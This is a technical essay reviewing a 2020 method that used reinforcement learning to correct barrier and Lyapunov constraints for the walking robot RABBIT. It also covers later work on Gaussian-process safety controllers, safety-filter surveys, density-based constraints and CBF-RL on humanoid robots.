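Reviewers 2 and 3 worried about measuring the accelerations needed to calculate the reward. Reviewer 3 feared that noise from numerical differentiation would reach the control inputs and destabilise the robot. The noise can do this only indirectly, because the program uses the numerical derivatives to calculate the reward and the trained controller does not need them. Noisy rewards can still produce bad corrections, and the Baxter experiment that Choi and colleagues cite on this point is only partly reassuring.

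The sensors on the real RABBIT measure only joint angles, so velocities as well as accelerations come from numerical differentiation. With RABBIT's time steps of 0.01 seconds, an error of 0.0001 radians in one reading can shift the calculated acceleration by a full radian per second squared. Filtering would reduce the noise but delay the signal. Baxter's training used steps of 0.05 seconds, over which the same error has 25 times less effect on the calculated acceleration.

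Training also requires measuring the contact forces, which is another obstacle. RABBIT's builders originally fitted a force sensor to the end of each leg, but replaced the sensors with contact switches because they were not robust enough. A switch detects whether the foot is touching the ground but not how hard it is pressing.

Reviewer 2 noted that the results came only from simulation and asked for a detailed analysis of the method's practicality. The stated limitations and extra mismatch tests partly address this, but Choi and colleagues report no hardware experiment. Taylor and colleagues had tried their learned barrier corrections on a physical Segway, though that is a much simpler machine. Reviewer 2 had also never seen exponential CBFs on a physical walking robot and asked why. Choi and colleagues don't answer this in the paper, though *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion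 with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) soon applied them to stepping stones for another biped, AMBER-3M.

### Design choices

Reviewer 2 asked why so many CLF controllers depend on input-output linearisation. Choi and colleagues use it because it supplies a CLF. RL-CLF-QP would work with a CLF from any other source, but all their experiments use the linearised version.

Reviewer 2 also wanted DDPG compared with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). Choi and colleagues write that conventional algorithms can solve their training problem, but they report results only for DDPG. The Baxter experiment they cite used PPO, so it is not direct evidence that DDPG can cope with real sensor noise.

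### Feasibility and the missing guarantee

Reviewer 2 praised the method for providing "safety guarantees" and asked why the QP might have no solution. Choi and colleagues state that they have no theoretical guarantee of feasibility, but they do not analyse when the QP would have no solution. Reviewer 1 thought they were right to admit the lack of a guarantee.

If the swinging foot is moving too fast towards the far edge of the stone, the motors have to push against the rest of the body to slow it down, which can increase the sideways force on the standing foot. If that force is already near the friction limit, the barrier may require a torque that the friction constraint forbids, leaving the QP with no solution. The slack variable doesn't help, because it relaxes only the CLF constraint. If the torque limit is also a constraint in the QP, it removes more of the possible solutions. If the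 simulator instead cuts the torques afterwards, the robot may violate constraints that the QP had met.

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the QP has a solution throughout the step and the corrected constraints are at least as strict as the true ones. Choi and colleagues prove neither condition for RABBIT. The 20 successful landings show that the controller can work with corrections that are only approximately right, but they don't guarantee that the next landing will succeed.

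## What became of the idea after 2020?

In November 2020, four months after the conference, Castañeda, Choi, Tomlin and Sreenath turned to Gaussian processes with a Berkeley colleague, Bike Zhang, because a neural network's predictions are difficult to verify. In the resulting paper, they cite the July method as one of several neural-network approaches that work in practice.

### Predictions with a margin of error

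A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how smooth an unknown function is. The designer expresses this assumption as a kernel k(x, x′), the expected covariance between the function's values at two states. A typical kernel is large for neighbouring states and falls towards zero as they move apart. Given N noisy measurements z, the prediction at a new state x has mean and variance

μ = k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹z and σ² = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*.

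The matrix K holds the kernel values between pairs of measured states, the vector k* holds those between x and each measured state, and σₙ is the noise level. The standard deviation σ is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

The quantity to learn is still the total error in dV/dt, a single number that depends on the state and the input. An ordinary kernel would ignore the fact that this error is linear in the input apart from a constant term. Castañeda and colleagues therefore use the kernel

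k₀(x, x′) + Σ uᵢuᵢ′kᵢ(x, x′),

with one term in the sum for each input. This amounts to giving β and every component of α a Gaussian process of its own, while measuring only their combined effect.

For the cart rolling downhill at its speed limit, the nominal dB/dt was −2 − u, the true one was −3 − u/2, and a single measurement at u = −2 gave a total error of −2. Suppose the Gaussian process initially assigns both β and α a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the measurement is exact. Its best estimates are then β = −0.4 and α = 0.8, which reproduce the measured total even though the correct values are −1 and 0.5. But the standard deviation of the predicted total is about 0.45·|u + 2|, which is zero at the input the cart has already tried and grows as the braking moves away from it. Fitting a neural network to the same measurement would not provide this measure of uncertainty.

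The new controller builds this uncertainty into the CLF constraint:

nominal dV/dt + μ(x, u) + κσ(x, u) + cV ≤ d,

where κ is the number of standard deviations to allow for. Since σ is the length of a vector that varies linearly with u, the constraint is no longer linear. It is a second-order cone constraint, which turns the QP into a second-order cone program (SOCP) and gives the controller its name, GP-CLF-SOCP. The problem remains convex, so a solver can reliably find the best input.

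Choosing κ is harder than the formula suggests. Castañeda and colleagues use a theorem by which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error lies within κσ of the prediction for all states and permitted inputs at once, provided that

κ² = 2M² + 300·G·ln³((N + 1)/δ).

G measures how much the data can reveal about the function, and M limits how irregular the function may be. M is usually unknown, and they suggest finding it by trial and error. A designer who could not justify the error bounds in a worst-case controller must now justify M instead.

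The formula also gives very large values of κ. With 425 measurements and 95 per cent confidence, its second term alone makes κ about 470 times the square root of G. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, including Choi, Sreenath and Tomlin, write in their survey *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that the strict value can be too conservative to use. Engineers commonly choose a constant instead, about two for a single error term at 95 per cent confidence. This constant bounds the error at any one state and input, but not necessarily at all of them at once, so a controller that uses it loses the theorem's guarantee.

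### When does a safe input exist?

In 2021 the same five researchers added a barrier constraint, with the margin subtracted:

nominal dB/dt + μ(x, u) − κσ(x, u) + γB ≥ 0.

The result is a second-order cone program called the GP-CBF-CLF-SOCP. As before, only the control Lyapunov function (CLF) constraint has a slack variable. A single linear barrier constraint always has a solution if the input affects it and no other limit applies, but a barrier constraint in cone form may have no solution even then.

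The cart is such a case, because no input passes after the first measurement. The estimate of dB/dt is then −2.4 − 0.2u. With κ = 2, each extra unit of braking beyond u = −2 raises this estimate by 0.2 but widens the margin by 0.9, and braking less than that also makes matters worse. If the second measurement, at u = −4, is also exact, it removes the uncertainty, and the controller then applies the correct input, u = −6.

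Castañeda and colleagues work out exactly when a solution exists. Let v be the predicted left-hand side of the barrier constraint at zero input, before subtracting the margin, and let w be the predicted effect of each input on it. If the effect of the input grows faster than the margin in some direction, a large enough input in that direction satisfies the constraint. To check this, the controller uses the margin κσ in the form |Qu + r| and computes the smallest eigenvalue of QᵀQ − wᵀw. If this eigenvalue is negative, a solution exists. Otherwise, the margin eventually grows at least as fast as the benefit in every direction, and a solution exists only if v is large enough relative to the uncertainty. They give an exact inequality for each remaining case.

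The eigenvalue is easy to compute, so the controller can check it before solving the optimisation problem. Castañeda and colleagues suggest using it to select data. This aim is less demanding than learning α and β completely, because the data only have to identify one direction in which the input reliably increases safety.

The analysis does not settle the feasibility problem for RABBIT. The 2021 optimisation problem has no torque limits, so the guaranteed solution may need a very large input, but the probability bound holds only for a bounded set of inputs. The conditions cover only one hard constraint, whereas the stepping-stone controller had two barriers and two force limits. They also apply to one instant at a time, so a controller can have a solution now and still move the robot to a state where it has none.

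### Small systems, slower controllers

The two papers tested the controllers in three simulations.

| System | Error in the nominal model | Behaviour of the nominal controller | Data points | Average computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Plant has twice the mass | Converges too slowly | 425 | 9.1 ms |
| Bicycle model of a vehicle | Friction missing; acceleration and steering inputs have the wrong strength | Oscillates around its path | 961 | 10.3 ms |
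| Cruise control | Plant has twice the mass and rolling resistance | Gets too close to the car ahead after about 7 s | 189 | 7.4 ms |

In each case the Gaussian-process controller performed much like one that knew the true dynamics. For the pendulum, Castañeda and colleagues began with data from a small region around the upright position. In each later episode they started short runs from the states and inputs where the prediction was least certain, and expanded the region as far as the controller could still guarantee that V would fall. This avoids collecting data from states from which the pendulum cannot recover.

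In the cruise-control test, both the mass and the rolling resistance were doubled, which made only the effect of the wheel force wrong, as with the torques in RABBIT's doubled-mass tests. The car had a target speed of 24 m/s but had to slow down to stay 1.8 seconds behind a car moving at 14 m/s. Castañeda and colleagues ran the nominal controller until it broke the distance limit, fitted a Gaussian process to the data, and then repeated the process with the new controller. Whenever one of these later runs failed, the optimisation problem stopped having a solution before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes the controller completed the whole run.

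That warning is useful, but it does not make the learning process safe. The first run ended in a violation. When the controller has no solution, a simulation can stop, but a car on the road still needs a control input.

Speed is another obstacle to using a Gaussian process on a walking robot. Nguyen and Sreenath had reported solving their QP in under a millisecond. The bicycle controller took a new measurement every 20 ms, and its slowest calculation took 20.4 ms. Even its average calculation time would be slightly too long for RABBIT's 10 ms control step. Wabersich and colleagues note that computing the variance takes work that grows with the square of the number of data points, and RABBIT has 14 state variables for the data to cover, compared with five in the bicycle model. The Gaussian process gives the error estimate that the neural network lacked, but neither paper shows that it can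 be used to control a walking robot.

### How the survey places the 2020 paper

A 2023 survey by Wabersich and colleagues covers safety filters, which change a proposed input only as much as safety requires. It groups learning methods by the information they give about the error that remains after learning. Robust methods bound the error, and probabilistic methods such as Gaussian processes describe its likely size. The survey lists the 2020 paper as an example of a third group, deterministic methods, which do neither. In practice, controllers in that group rely on constraints tightened by a safety margin that the designer tunes by hand. Choi was one of the survey's three joint first authors, so this classification is partly a self-assessment.

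The survey is also relevant to the reviewers' worry about numerical differentiation. Wabersich and colleagues took recorded Segway data with known true derivatives and compared two ways of estimating them: simple differences between successive readings, and the slopes of smooth curves fitted to the readings. The simple differences accumulated nearly twice the error of the better curves. Some smoothing helped even though it made the curve follow the readings less closely. The 2020 training program could have fitted curves too, since it could calculate the rewards after an episode ended.

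Two other kinds of safety filter address what a CBF constraint leaves out. A predictive filter plans several steps ahead and accepts an input only if the plan ends in a set where the system can stay safe. If such a plan exists now and the model is accurate, the filter will continue to have a solution, because at each step it can reuse the rest of the previous plan and add one more safe step. The CBF-QP has no such plan to reuse, but solving it takes much less computation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, updating the safe set took 206.6 seconds on average.

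### Staying near the training data

Choi and Tomlin also worked with machine-learning researchers at Berkeley on a different way to deal with unreliable predictions, which is to keep the system where it has plenty of data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, start from the density P(s, a) of the training data at state s and action a. A controller that simply avoids actions with low density can still get into trouble, because a familiar action may lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. They therefore assign to each state and action the value

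G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)].

G is the negative log of the lowest density on the system's best available path, meaning the one where that lowest density is highest. If G is at most −log c, some sequence of actions keeps the density at c or above indefinitely. The name comes from the resemblance to a CLF, since some action always keeps G from rising, just as some input always makes V shrink.

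The program learns G from recorded data by repeatedly replacing its value with the larger of two numbers, the unfamiliarity of the present step and the lowest G available at the next one. Kang and colleagues used the learned G to constrain a planner that relied on a learned model of the dynamics. They tested it in simulation on a one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose had to stay near a target. With the best threshold for each method, the planner earned more reward on every task under this constraint than with a plain density limit, a limit based on disagreement between several models, or no limit. Performance depended heavily on the threshold. The hopper fell over when the limit was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

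The guarantee assumes that G is correct, but G is learned. Kang and colleagues bound the effect of errors in G, but note that familiar data do not ensure an accurate prediction. RABBIT's torso load is a likely example. An unloaded robot could pass through the same positions and velocities as the heavy robot used in training, under similar torques, and respond quite differently. A measure of how familiar the states and actions are would probably miss this difference.

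### Learning the whole constraint

A later paper by Choi, Sreenath and Tomlin, with Will Lavanakul, returns to constraints on the input and learns them from scratch. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, observe that a CBF affects the controller only through an inequality of the form

a(x)ᵀu ≥ b(x).

For an ordinary CBF, a is ∇B·g and b is −∇B·f − γB. The 2020 method calculated a and b from the nominal model and learned corrections to them. Lavanakul and colleagues train a network to output a and b directly, without a nominal model or a barrier function. They cite the 2020 paper among the methods that need a nominal model. For a robot with four motors, a and b together contain five numbers, as many as the earlier network produced for each constraint.

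One version uses supervised learning. It requires a set of states that the system can always stay inside, given the right inputs. The program samples states from this set, applies random inputs to each for a short time, and records whether the system is still inside. The network then learns to separate the inputs that kept the system inside from those that did not, with a heavier penalty for accepting an unsafe input than for rejecting a safe one. In tests with a simulated vehicle, the length of time each input was applied worked like a safety margin. With 0.1 seconds, the vehicle passed close to the forbidden region, and with one second, the filter intervened much earlier.

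The labels can provide a constraint where a certificate function (a CBF or similar function that defines the safe set) cannot. In a jet-engine model, the available certificate function was zero throughout the safe set, so its gradient gave the controller no information. But someone still has to find the safe set, and Lavanakul and colleagues acknowledge that certificate functions remain important for verifying it.

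The other version uses reinforcement learning and does not use the set. The network receives a reward for each step on which the system stays within the original safety limits. Reinforcement learning has a clearer purpose here than in the 2020 paper because it may take many steps to find out whether an input was safe, whereas in the 2020 paper the correct total error was available after one time step.

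In three tasks with a cart that had to balance a pole while staying within 0.5 units of the centre, the supervised filter allowed no violations. The filter trained by reinforcement learning allowed far fewer than a standard method that learns the task and the safety limits together. Neither filter needed retraining for a new task. A harder test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables and six inputs, which had to keep its torso above a minimum height. With the reinforcement-learning filter, the robot violated the limit about as often as with the standard method, but it earned more typical task rewards, close to those of a controller with no safety limit. Lavanakul and colleagues noticed that the running controller visited states unlike those on which they had trained the filter.

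Choi is now an assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and directs the SCI Autonomy Lab. The lab officially started in November 2025, and its research topics include using recorded trajectories to construct and update safety constraints, as well as newer interests such as teams of robots and air traffic.

### Walking robots outside Berkeley

The reviewers of the 2020 paper had wanted evidence from hardware. A group at Caltech provided some for a related method in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*. The method learns how model error affects the barriers for stepping stones, and the group tested it in simulation and on AMBER-3M, a physical two-legged robot. In the results that Wabersich and colleagues reproduce, learning reduced violations of the foot-placement constraints, and the barrier for one foot stayed above zero afterwards.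 This supports the idea of using data to correct a barrier constraint on a real walking robot, but the experiments did not test the 2020 training method or correct stability, safety and contact-force constraints together.

More recent work at Caltech uses the barrier function during training instead of at run time. In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues train a neural network in simulation to control a humanoid robot. A CBF filter corrects each unsafe action the network proposes, and a reward encourages the network to propose actions that need no correction. The researchers remove the filter after training. They argue that a filter is not ideal at run time because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and an uncertain estimate of its own state.

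CBF-RL applies the barrier to a simplified model whose input is a velocity instead of a set of motor torques. For a barrier on position, the filter therefore depends on how the robot's joints move its body, but not on how heavy its parts are. With a single barrier h, the filter leaves a proposed velocity v unchanged if ∇h·v + αh ≥ 0, where α is now a positive constant. Otherwise, it uses a short formula instead of the QP to find the smallest change that restores the inequality. Yang and colleagues randomly vary the simulated robot's dynamics during training to prepare the network for errors in the full model, but they do not estimate the error on the actual robot.

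They tried the trained network on a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. It avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, under commands that would have made a network trained without the barrier fail. They also prove that, in the simplified model with time steps of length Δt,

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ·h(start) − μ/(αΔt),

where μ bounds the error from using discrete steps and the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. However, the proof is for a controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every step. Once the filter is gone, nothing enforces that condition on the robot, and its safety depends on how well the network learned to satisfy it.
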